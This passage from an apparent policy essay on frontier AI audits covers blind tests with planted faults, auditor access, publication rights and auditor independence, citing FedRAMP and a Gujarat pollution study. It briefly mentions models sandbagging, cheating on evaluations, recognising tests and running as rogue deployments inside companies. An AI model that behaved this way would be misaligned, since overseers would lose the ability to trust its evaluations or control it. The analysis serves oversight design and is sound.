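Automation makes it less clear whom the provider is testing. In Anthropic's sabotage test, the agent caught one saboteur alone and three when working with an experienced researcher. An audit firm could pass with its best researcher and then send customers the agent's report. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that an automated auditor's results can depend on the context it receives. The test result should therefore list the agent's version, its instructions and tools, and what people did, and should lapse if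 any of these change substantially. One advantage of automation is that an agent, unlike a human auditor, can take a test many times without remembering the answers.

### A blind test inside an ordinary commission

The Houston Forensic Science Center tests its staff without telling them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the process. The center studied how evidence normally reaches six of its sections, including toxicology and firearms, then submitted invented cases that looked the same. These blind tests are in addition to the annual tests that accreditation requires.

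A scheme for model audits could work in a similar way. When audit firms join, they would agree that they might be tested without notice in the next two years. The test provider would find a developer willing to help, copy one of its models, and decide at random whether to plant a fault in the copy. All copies would receive some harmless extra training, so that auditors couldn't use signs of recent training to tell which ones had a planted fault. The work could take place on the developer's own computers, and only a few employees would need to know about the test.

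Before the audit, the provider would check that the fault appears reliably and give a third party a sealed description of it. The developer would then commission the audit with its usual contract, fee, deadline and access. The auditor would probably ask for the training record, so the provider would have to prepare one that omits the planted fault but is otherwise accurate. She would learn about the test only after signing her report, and nobody would publish that report as a finding about the real model. An official at the regulator would need to know about the test in case she found something alarming and wanted to warn the regulator at once.

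The provider would score whether the auditor reached the right conclusion and whether her evidence supported it. Taylor and colleagues used a referee for this. To win, their auditing team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and at most 50% confident that each sound model was. The team also had to submit evidence that the referee found clear enough.

Blind commissions are too expensive to run often. At the price Brundage and colleagues estimate for a time-limited audit, 14 of them would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million. But a few are enough to reveal a large gap between what an auditor can do and what she normally does. If she catches 90% of faults in open tests but only two out of six in blind ones, bad luck is unlikely to be the reason, because an auditor with a 90% catch rate would do that badly less than once in 700 times. Back-checks, which a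 later section covers, can test her diligence on real products more cheaply, but nobody knows in advance which faults she should find.

Adding altered copies to real commissions would be cheaper. The developer would send the auditor three versions of its model, labelled A, B and C. One would be the product and the others would come from the test provider. The auditor would know that some versions might be altered, but not which ones, so she could not safely neglect any. A firm that did seven such audits a year, with an average of one faulty copy in each, would complete a 14-fault test in two years.

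A fake commission would be hardest to keep secret from embedded evaluators, such as those in the OpenAI pilot, because someone who works in the developer's office for months and talks to its engineers would probably hear about it. With labelled copies, the developer only has to hide which ones were altered, although it would still have to keep the evaluator away from the records of who trained them.

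## What auditors are allowed to see and to report

A firm that finds all 14 planted faults has shown what it can do with the access it had during the test. It may find far fewer in a real audit if the vendor only lets it type questions into the assistant. And if the contract lets the vendor keep the findings secret, hospitals may never hear about the faults the firm does find.

Access is what an auditor can examine, including the model, the company's records and its staff. Voice is what she may say about it, and to whom, without the company's consent. The chance that a hospital learns of a fault is the chance that the auditor finds it multiplied by the chance that she is allowed to report it. An auditor who finds 80% of faults but may report only a quarter of them can therefore tell the hospital about no more faults than one who finds 20% and may report them all.

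A vendor gains most from suppressing a bad report if nobody knows that the audit took place. Suppose all 1,000 vendors in the earlier example hire the auditor with the 80% detection rate and the 5% false alarm rate, and those that fail hide the result. Then 125 vendors have no pass to show, and 80 of their assistants (64%) are faulty, so hospitals can avoid assistants without a pass. If only half of the vendors commission an audit, and nobody knows which, the 62 or so failures are hidden among 500 assistants that nobody audited, and only 16% of the assistants without a pass are faulty. The right to disclose that an audit took place is therefore valuable even without the right to disclose its result.

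### Microsoft's GCC High

The US government created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) so that agencies would not each have to vet the same cloud services. A cloud company hires and pays an outside assessor, an agency may add its own review, and FedRAMP's staff then check the whole package. Buyers take the resulting authorisation to mean that the government has approved the service's security.

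In 2026, ProPublica reported that one product received this seal even though the reviewers never found out how well it protected data. It based the account on internal memos, logs and minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The product was Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a suite of Microsoft office services for some of the government's most sensitive information. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020 after an outside assessment and its own review, and soon began using it. FedRAMP's public marketplace then listed GCC High as "in process", and FedRAMP's review started that April.

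The reviewers asked for diagrams of how data travels between servers and where Microsoft encrypts it, since an intruder can read anything that travels unencrypted. Microsoft said drawing these for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. Months later, the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not specify where it encrypted and decrypted the data. According to the reviewers, Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

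Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and found other ways to share the information. John Bergin, its main contact with the government, complained that there was no standard for the diagrams and called the requests a "rock fetching exercise". That complaint is fair, but FedRAMP did send Microsoft a template, and the company could have explained without a diagram where it encrypted the data.

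The two assessors Microsoft hired, Coalfire and later Kratos, apparently had the same difficulty. FedRAMP knew that a firm might not want to criticise the client that pays it, so it encouraged assessors to tell it confidentially what they had left out of their official reports. A former reviewer told ProPublica that both firms did so in 2020, saying it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed.

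Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would sign off on a product it could not fully vet. It stands by its recommendation of GCC High, says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams, and does not regard its talks with FedRAMP as a back channel. Coalfire did not respond to written questions. Microsoft says it knows of no back channel and that none was needed. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, did not answer questions about the channel, but said an assessor should state such problems in a formal finding so that the company can fix them.

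If the former reviewer is right, the assessors could raise concerns with FedRAMP but not with the agencies buying the product. Those agencies could see a favourable official assessment and a marketplace listing. This channel to FedRAMP probably gave it information it would otherwise have lacked, but it also let the assessors sign reports that omitted their main reservation.

In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start again. One reviewer told Justice Department officials that each time the team had managed to see into a "black box", it had found an issue. If every part the reviewers examined had a problem, they had good reason to expect more in the parts for which documents were missing.

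Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the assessor and the department. He later told ProPublica that if FedRAMP distrusted the assessors it had approved, it should raise that with the assessors. Melinda Rogers, the department's chief information officer, who had authorised GCC High in 2020, supported him. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says the hiring was unconnected to the decisions about GCC High.

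A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team, which got through only two of the many services. The team found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft says it never received this feedback. FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions for continued oversight and a cover report warning of unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that a refusal would affect several agencies already using the product.

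The GSA did not answer questions about GCC High. It said more generally that FedRAMP now has stronger oversight, and that its role is to make sure agencies have enough information, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. This is a poor defence of the decision, because the reviewers' main complaint was that they did not have enough information. Microsoft says it has met the conditions of the authorisation.

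ProPublica does not link any breach to the missing diagrams, but the Justice Department had been unaware of at least one important fact about the service. It learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain the department's systems, although department rules barred non-citizens from such work without a waiver. Microsoft concedes that its written security plan did not mention foreign engineers, but says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. The company has since ended the practice.

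### How early adoption removed the power to refuse

FedRAMP lost power to refuse GCC High as more agencies adopted it. When a product is refused before anyone has adopted it, the vendor loses some sales and buyers go to a competitor. Once buyers are using the product, a refusal forces them to move their email and documents elsewhere, and the official who first approved it has to explain why.

Suppose using a badly examined assistant would cost a hospital $40,000 in expected harm. Choosing another product at the outset would cost $10,000, but replacing the assistant once it is in use would cost $100,000. A reviewer who weighs these costs will reject the assistant before hospitals adopt it and approve it afterwards, on the same evidence.

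The vendor also has less reason to answer questions once it can sell without answering them. Other agencies took the Justice Department's approval as a sign that GCC High met federal standards, and Microsoft marketed the product to defence contractors as meeting the requirements. When contractors began to worry that they were out of compliance, Pentagon officials called FedRAMP about the delay, putting it under pressure from the organisations its review was supposed to protect.

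A scheme could allow provisional use but end it automatically on a fixed date unless the vendor has supplied the evidence agreed at the start. Buyers would then know they needed an alternative. This would delay some good products, and the Justice Department considered the cloud an improvement on the government's old data centres. But with an open-ended review, the vendor gets most of the benefit of approval while it waits.

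Model audits often happen after release too. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR said its confidence rested partly on the model having been public for weeks without major incidents. METR was right to count this as evidence, but an auditor who relies on it cannot give the same assurance before a release.

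### What each kind of access can support

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the first full case for deeper access in 2024, arguing that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot assess a model rigorously. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie, Casper and colleagues tried to define the options, distinguishing access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

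Auditors can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor sees outputs and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability of each token or some of the activations. White-box access covers everything, including permission to retrain the model.

Even a little more access, such as to token probabilities, can help an auditor. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who only reads outputs needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An auditor with grey-box access can instead feed the answer to the model, read off the probability of each token given those before it, and multiply them to get the probability of the whole answer. She still has to guess the wording, and a model can express the same dangerous content in many ways.

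| Access | What the auditor can support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | "Changing the insurer altered at most one rank in 1,000 in records like these" | Why the ranks stayed the same, and whether the model recognised a test |
| Written reasoning and token probabilities | "The model rarely mentions payment, and these harmful answers are very unlikely" | Whether the written reasoning reflects the actual computation |
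| Activations, with permission to change them | "The model represents payment, and removing this signal changes the ranks" | Faults that her tools cannot read |
| Weights, with permission to retrain | "Brief training did not bring out a hidden ability" | How the model came to behave as it does |
| Training data and records | "The developer did not train the model on the signal we measured" | Anything missing from the records |
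| Staff interviews | "Engineers say that managers overruled the release rule twice" | Anything the staff do not know or will not say |

More access does not always improve an audit. In the hidden-objective game, the team without training data failed, but in AuditBench, white-box tools often added little to well-designed conversations. The auditor should therefore decide what access she needs based on the claim she has to support. She may need only activations and the training record to find out whether payment affects the ranking, while finding out who can stop a release requires interviews rather than activations.

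The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and information. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access with substantial information for a large jump in capability. White-box access with comprehensive information would suit a step-change in capability or a release that depends on the evaluation's outcome. Auditors and developers can use these levels as a starting point for negotiation, although somebody has to estimate in advance how capable a model will be.

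### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only black-box access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes somewhat better access for GPT-5. Outside testers received early versions of the model, selected internal results and, for some tests, versions with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's reasoning directly. OpenAI does not list activations or weights among the things it shared.

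METR used GPT-5's reasoning to judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of cheating in the process. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", which increased METR's confidence that its results were not misleading. A checklist is an easy way to learn about things an evaluator cannot inspect, but its value depends on the company's honesty.

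Evaluators were also short of time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the European code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. It also quotes Anthropic's explanation that Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop. Apollo's decision was more useful to readers than a hurried assessment, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the reason.

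For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. An auditor with access only to public products would have had little basis for this conclusion.

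METR also had access to material behind the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on such material, so readers could at least tell which ones they had to take on trust.

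### The four AI Assurance Levels

Each of Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) combines a duration, a degree of access and a set of methods.

| Level | Typical audit | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, with black-box access to several versions of one system and some internal information | Most of the company's statements, including that its documents match its practice |
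| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with grey-box access, internal safety documents and interviews | That the parts she sampled are representative and the company is not actively deceiving her |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with white-box access to all models and authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks, and that well-studied cryptography is sound |

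An auditor at the first two levels can find mistakes and careless work but would probably miss deliberate fraud. At AAL-2, for example, she reruns a sample of the company's evaluations. This would expose selective reporting in that sample, but not a model the company never told her about.

To rule out hidden models, an auditor needs compute accounting, which means tracking what the company's chips were doing and checking that the records add up. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for a 30-day month, for a total of 72 million chip-hours. If the auditor can account for 95% of this time, 3.6 million chip-hours remain unexplained. Those hours could be idle time and repairs, or a sizeable secret training run. Retraining a small model like the hospital assistant might take only a few thousand chip-hours, too few for the auditor to notice.

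This is one reason the top two levels are not yet feasible. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if substantial investment began soon, and they called both dates uncertain. AAL-3 requires cryptographic records of how a company trained its models and automatic detection of undisclosed training. For AAL-4, auditors would also have to verify the hardware itself, including by destroying sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to verifying arms control treaties and roughly estimate that either of the top levels could cost several million dollars a year.

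Like the Common Criteria's EALs, the levels grade the evidence rather than the product, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. But an EAL applies to one product, within whatever scope the vendor chose, whereas a higher AAL also means that the auditor examined more of the company and relied less on its honesty.

Including scope in the level should help with the problem illustrated by Windows 2000, whose buyers could see "EAL4" without seeing the assumption that users were not hostile. But individual audits may still focus on particular risks. A developer could commission an AAL-2 audit of its defences against cyberattacks and advertise itself as "AAL-2 audited", and a hospital might think this covered biased rankings. No certification body confirms that an audit reached the level claimed for it, either. Whenever auditors quote a level, they should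 therefore give the risk, the systems and the conclusion in the same sentence, such as "at AAL-2, we found no payment bias in the March version of the assistant".

### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about what auditors see and report. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards. Outsiders can learn trade secrets even from modest access. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which researchers used token probabilities to infer details of a model's size and architecture. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. If an auditor finds a reliable way around a safety filter, her report could help criminals.

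Testing can cause an incident. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, an outside company that tests its models for cybersecurity, had misconfigured an environment meant to be isolated, so the models could reach the public internet. Auditors should have to show that they can contain a dangerous model before they get access to it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, supports outside assessments "in appropriate contexts" to confirm a developer's own results, test its claims by different methods, and supply expertise it lacks. It regards them as a complement to internal work, not a replacement. Developers would engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. It says assessors should receive only the "minimum information necessary", while the developer protects intellectual property such as training data and weights.

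Limiting auditors to the information they need follows the same principle as giving each employee only the permissions a job requires, as security engineers do. But if the developer decides what is necessary, it can honestly leave out a record that would have revealed a fault, because nobody there thought it relevant. The auditor cannot easily object, since she does not know the record exists. Brundage and colleagues propose quick escalation and independent mediation for such disputes, which would let the developer raise objections without also ruling on them.

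Several arrangements could protect secrets without leaving the auditor blind:

- **Work on site.** The auditor uses the developer's computers, and no copy of the weights leaves the building. Companies that are considering a merger already use "clean rooms" and restricted teams to examine each other's secrets.
- **Controlled interfaces.** The auditor sends a request, such as removing a direction at layer 30, and the developer's system runs it and returns the changed ranks. She can study the model without holding its weights, but must confirm that the system runs the right model.
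- **Secure enclaves.** These are protected areas of a chip in which the developer's model and the auditor's tests can meet without either side seeing the other's data. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in production.
- **Tiered reports.** The board, senior executives and sometimes regulators receive the full report. The public receives a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.

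An enclave suits a test that the auditor has fully specified beforehand, because both sides can agree on which results may leave it. It suits exploration less well, because an interpretability researcher often looks at one activation to decide which to examine next, and each extra result she takes out may reveal more about the model. She may have to explore on site and use the enclave only for the final test.

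Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees them could train the next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on the tests without the auditor's consent. Auditors can also reduce the risk of leaking information themselves. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

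Tiered reports are the best way to report dangerous findings. The auditor can tell the public that she bypassed a filter in three out of ten attempts, and give the method only to the developer and a regulator. But if the developer decides what belongs in the public tier, it can remove findings that are embarrassing rather than dangerous.

### Who controls publication

Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, assessors could publish work based on unreleased models only after OpenAI had reviewed and approved it in writing. The definition of confidential information covered the assessor's own work and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. One excerpt also exempts noncommercial research on publicly available versions from approval. But the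 approval clause does not limit OpenAI's grounds for refusal, and an assessor who may not reveal the terms cannot explain why a report was not published.

METR negotiated a stronger position for its spring 2026 report. The four companies had no right to approve publication, though METR showed them a draft a week beforehand as a courtesy. But they could remove or anonymise their own non-public information, and any company could have left the project silently before approving what METR might disclose about that company. METR admits that it offered this option partly to maintain good relations, and that it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

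METR stands by its conclusions, and its frankness makes them easier to believe. But a reader of the report could not have known if a fifth company had taken part and withdrawn after a bad result. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for this work, although companies have provided access and free use of their models. So an auditor can hold back even when the company she audits doesn't pay her, because she needs its goodwill to be let in again.

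By November, METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reporting that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

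The reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and outside experts cannot check whether they would have agreed with its interpretation. They have to rely on METR's judgement, as customers rely on a laboratory whose report is secret, although they do know who did the work and roughly what is missing.

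METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. An auditor who needed Anthropic's approval to publish might have had to leave out that disagreement.

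Any audit that asks for public trust should come with the main terms of its contract. Brundage and colleagues point out that standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. Readers need to know at least the following:

- **Scope changes.** How does the audit differ from the original scope statement, and at whose request?
- **Vetoes and withdrawal.** Can the company block the report, redact it or leave the process, and did it use any of these rights? The auditor should be free to announce the audit when it starts, so that a withdrawal is visible.
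- **Review periods.** How long does the company have to comment, and on what? It should be able to correct errors and flag secrets, but the auditor should be free to publish once the period ends, with any remaining objections attached.
- **Other recipients.** Can the auditor take a serious concern to the board or a regulator without permission? She should also have to put any reservation that affects her conclusion in the official report, which the assessors of GCC High allegedly did not do.
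- **Refused requests.** What did the auditor ask for and not receive, and which conclusions does this affect?

If a client refuses a request and financial auditors cannot get enough evidence, they have to qualify their opinion or decline to give one. The auditor of the hospital assistant might likewise write that she asked for the training record in March, that the vendor refused, citing trade secrets, and that she therefore cannot rule out that the vendor trained the model to hide the payment signal from her probe.

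## Who appoints and pays the auditor

An auditor who reports that a vendor refused to give her the training record may lose that vendor as a client. If she expects this, she may leave the refusal out of her report, even when her contract allows her to mention it. An auditor is independent of a vendor to the extent that the vendor cannot reward or punish her for what she reports.

The auditee may hold four powers over her:

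- appointment, the choice of who does the audit
- the fee, which the auditee can push so low that the firm cannot afford proper tests
- renewal, the decision to hire the same firm again next year
- other business, such as consulting or software, which may be worth more to the firm than the audit

AEF-1, the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, prohibits payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues support this rule but consider it insufficient, because an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable finding.

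An AI auditor can also depend on the developer for things beyond the audit fee. The auditor needs the developer's permission to study the next model, and even METR, which takes no fee, has made concessions partly for that reason. The developer may also give the auditor free computing credit, and the auditor's colleagues may hope to work there or own shares from a previous job. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold shares if they disclose them, because a complete ban might leave too few experts.

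The small number of frontier developers makes financial independence harder still. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that earned all its income equally from the six accord companies would get 16.7% from each. To bring each below 10%, it would have to earn more than 40% of its income elsewhere.

### The Gujarat experiment

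The best evidence on these powers comes from a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, the state had required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private firm, which measured the plant's air and water pollution in three seasons and sent the results to the plant and the regulator.

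This system already had safeguards much like those now proposed for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm that filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

The audits were unreliable anyway. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors therefore probably never took all the readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

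The experiment covered 473 plants, of which 240 stayed in the old system and 233 entered a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks of the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the probability but not the dates.
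- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the experiment, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The researchers suggest that auditors reported readings just below the limit because these attracted less attention than very low ones.

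Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. If every error favoured the plant, the back-checks suggest that auditors flagged roughly 35% of the readings that were over the limit in the old system and 86% in the new one.

Some firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on recruiting more honest auditors. Likewise, an AI audit firm that customers trust for its good name may report differently under different terms.

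About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator enforced the limits. It often ordered plants closed or disconnected when they exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but seldom for small violations, so the worst polluters had the most to lose from an honest report. By the same logic, honest model audits will change developers' behaviour only if somebody acts on the results. Gujarat's government adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues.

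The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. Without back-checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business. An assigned auditor paid a very low fee could not afford to measure anything.

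Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors began to receive extra pay for accuracy. But this pay began at every plant in the new system at once, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise. A government that adopts only the central pool therefore cannot cite Gujarat as proof that the pool will work by itself.

The results cover only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat also measured the same pollutants with the same standard procedures, an advantage that model auditing lacks.

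### When it pays to shade a report

Suppose the hospital vendor's auditor finds that payment affects the ranking. She shades her report if she leaves this out or plays it down. This does not pay if

*G* < *q* × *e* × *P*

where *G* is her gain from shading, *q* is the chance of a back-check, *e* is the chance that a back-check exposes the error and *P* is the penalty, including any income she loses later.

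If next year's contract would bring the auditor's firm a profit of $100,000, and a clean report raises the chance of renewal by 50 percentage points, the firm's expected gain from a clean report is $50,000. With Gujarat's 20% chance of a back-check and a measurement that exposes a false report 95% of the time, the penalty has to exceed $50,000/(0.2 × 0.95), or about $263,000, to deter a false report. Losing the contract for three years, at $100,000 a year, would be enough.

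A repeat interpretability audit may be much less reliable. If the second auditor finds a payment bias only half the time, the penalty has to exceed $500,000. Honest auditors also face a new risk, because the second auditor may raise a false alarm or find a fault that the first one missed in good faith. Let *f* be the chance that a back-check makes an honest auditor look guilty. If the scheme punishes every disagreement, the condition becomes

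*G* < *q* × (*e* − *f*) × *P*

Suppose both auditors detect 50% of faults and raise false alarms on 5% of sound models, their mistakes are independent, and 10% of assistants are faulty. A back-check would then contradict about 7.5% of honest clean reports. The penalty would have to rise to about $588,000, and an honest firm would lose an average of about $8,800 in undeserved penalties per clean report. If the back-check exposed a shaded report only 10% of the time, the necessary penalty would be $10 million and the honest firm's average loss would be $150,000 per clean report. That is more than its profit, so no honest firm would accept the contract.

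Splitting the back-check into two parts would avoid most of this problem. In the first part, the second auditor reruns the original tests on the same weights, with the same records, layers and thresholds. The numbers should be almost identical if the first auditor was honest, so this would expose invented results with little risk to honest auditors. It would not expose an auditor who deliberately chose an uninformative layer.

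The second part is a fresh search with other methods. It can reveal problems that the firm missed in good faith. These misses should count towards the firm's measured detection rate, but no single one should trigger a penalty.

The number of audits also matters. Auditors in Gujarat submitted more than 13,000 readings over two years, which gave the researchers plenty of data on who was accurate. If each of the six accord companies had one audit a year, a 20% rule would produce an average of 1.2 back-checks a year, and none in about one year out of four. A model-audit scheme should probably back-check every audit at least in part. In the example with the unreliable repeat audit, this would lower the necessary penalty from $588,000 to about $118,000.

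Random assignment removes most of the gain from pleasing the vendor, since the vendor no longer decides on renewal. But a flat fee rewards an auditor for skipping work. An auditor who saves $200,000 by doing half of a $500,000 audit gains four times what she would have gained by shading her report. Audits therefore need back-checks even when the auditor has no reason to please the vendor.

### Arrangements proposed for AI

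Brundage and colleagues list several ways to fund audits but don't recommend any yet, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives to having the auditee pay work. The main proposals divide the powers as follows.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Main remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and cooling-off periods | Developer | Developer | Renewal by the developer |
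| Pooled levy with assignment | Administrator of the pool | All developers jointly | Whoever controls the pool |
| Licensed private verifiers | Developer, from an approved list | Developer | Renewal by the developer |
| Liability insurance | Insurer | Insurer, out of premiums | The insurer's limited share of the harm |
| Philanthropy | Auditor and developer, by agreement | Donors | Access, and the donors' goodwill |
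| Government evaluation | Government | Taxpayers | Political control |

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. For such contracts, Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards that could start immediately, including a public register of conflicts of interest, limits on consulting, and cooling-off periods for people who move between an auditor and a developer.

But disclosing an auditor's conflict of interest does not remove it. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Brundage and colleagues require that someone other than the auditee pay for the audit at the third of their four assurance levels. They also wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026,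 which is also the accord's deadline for hiring auditors.

A pooled levy is the closest to the Gujarat design. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs roughly $1 million. At that price, the six companies could pay for one audit each and a full repeat of every audit for $12 million a year, or $2 million per company. The biggest difficulty is that a random draw can assign a difficult audit to a firm that lacks the competence to do it. The pool also needs an administrator, and if that is an industry body, the developers jointly regain the power to appoint auditors.

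In the third proposal, governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private firms to check whether developers achieve them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed this idea as "regulatory markets". *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such laws, describes a voluntary version that gives participating developers a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Fathom argues that this would separate the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard. Supporters expect competing firms to keep up with the technology better than an agency could.

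However, the firms would be competing for the developers' business. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay also published by the Institute for Law and AI, makes this objection to several American proposals. One is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, which would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot under which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it from liability. Such legal benefits make a clean report more valuable to the developer, and so make a lenient verifier more attractive. The threat of losing a licence could discourage leniency, but only if the government detects it.

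The same essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. Suppose a developer must carry $100 million of cover, and its insurer estimates a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, for an expected cost of $2 million a year. If a lenient auditor has missed a fault that raises the chance to 6%, the real expected cost is $6 million and the insurer has charged far too little. The insurer therefore has a reason to choose a strict auditor, while a developer paying for its own certificate does not.

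But the insurer cares only about harm it might have to pay for. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected cost to society is $1 million a year, but if the insurer's payout is capped at $100 million, its own expected cost is only $10,000 a year, so it would not pay for much auditing. It would also have little interest in the hospital's biased rankings if the patients never found out why they had waited so long, because they would not make a claim.

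Insurers may not want the role either. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wave of policy terms that exclude AI and a lack of data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. CSIS recommends preparing federal support for catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot absorb. This might bring insurers back, but it would not make them care about losses above their own limit. Insurers might also not be strict. In a post for LawAI, an employee of the AI Underwriting Company, which helps insurers price AI risk, asks whether outside verification will turn into "box-ticking exercises".

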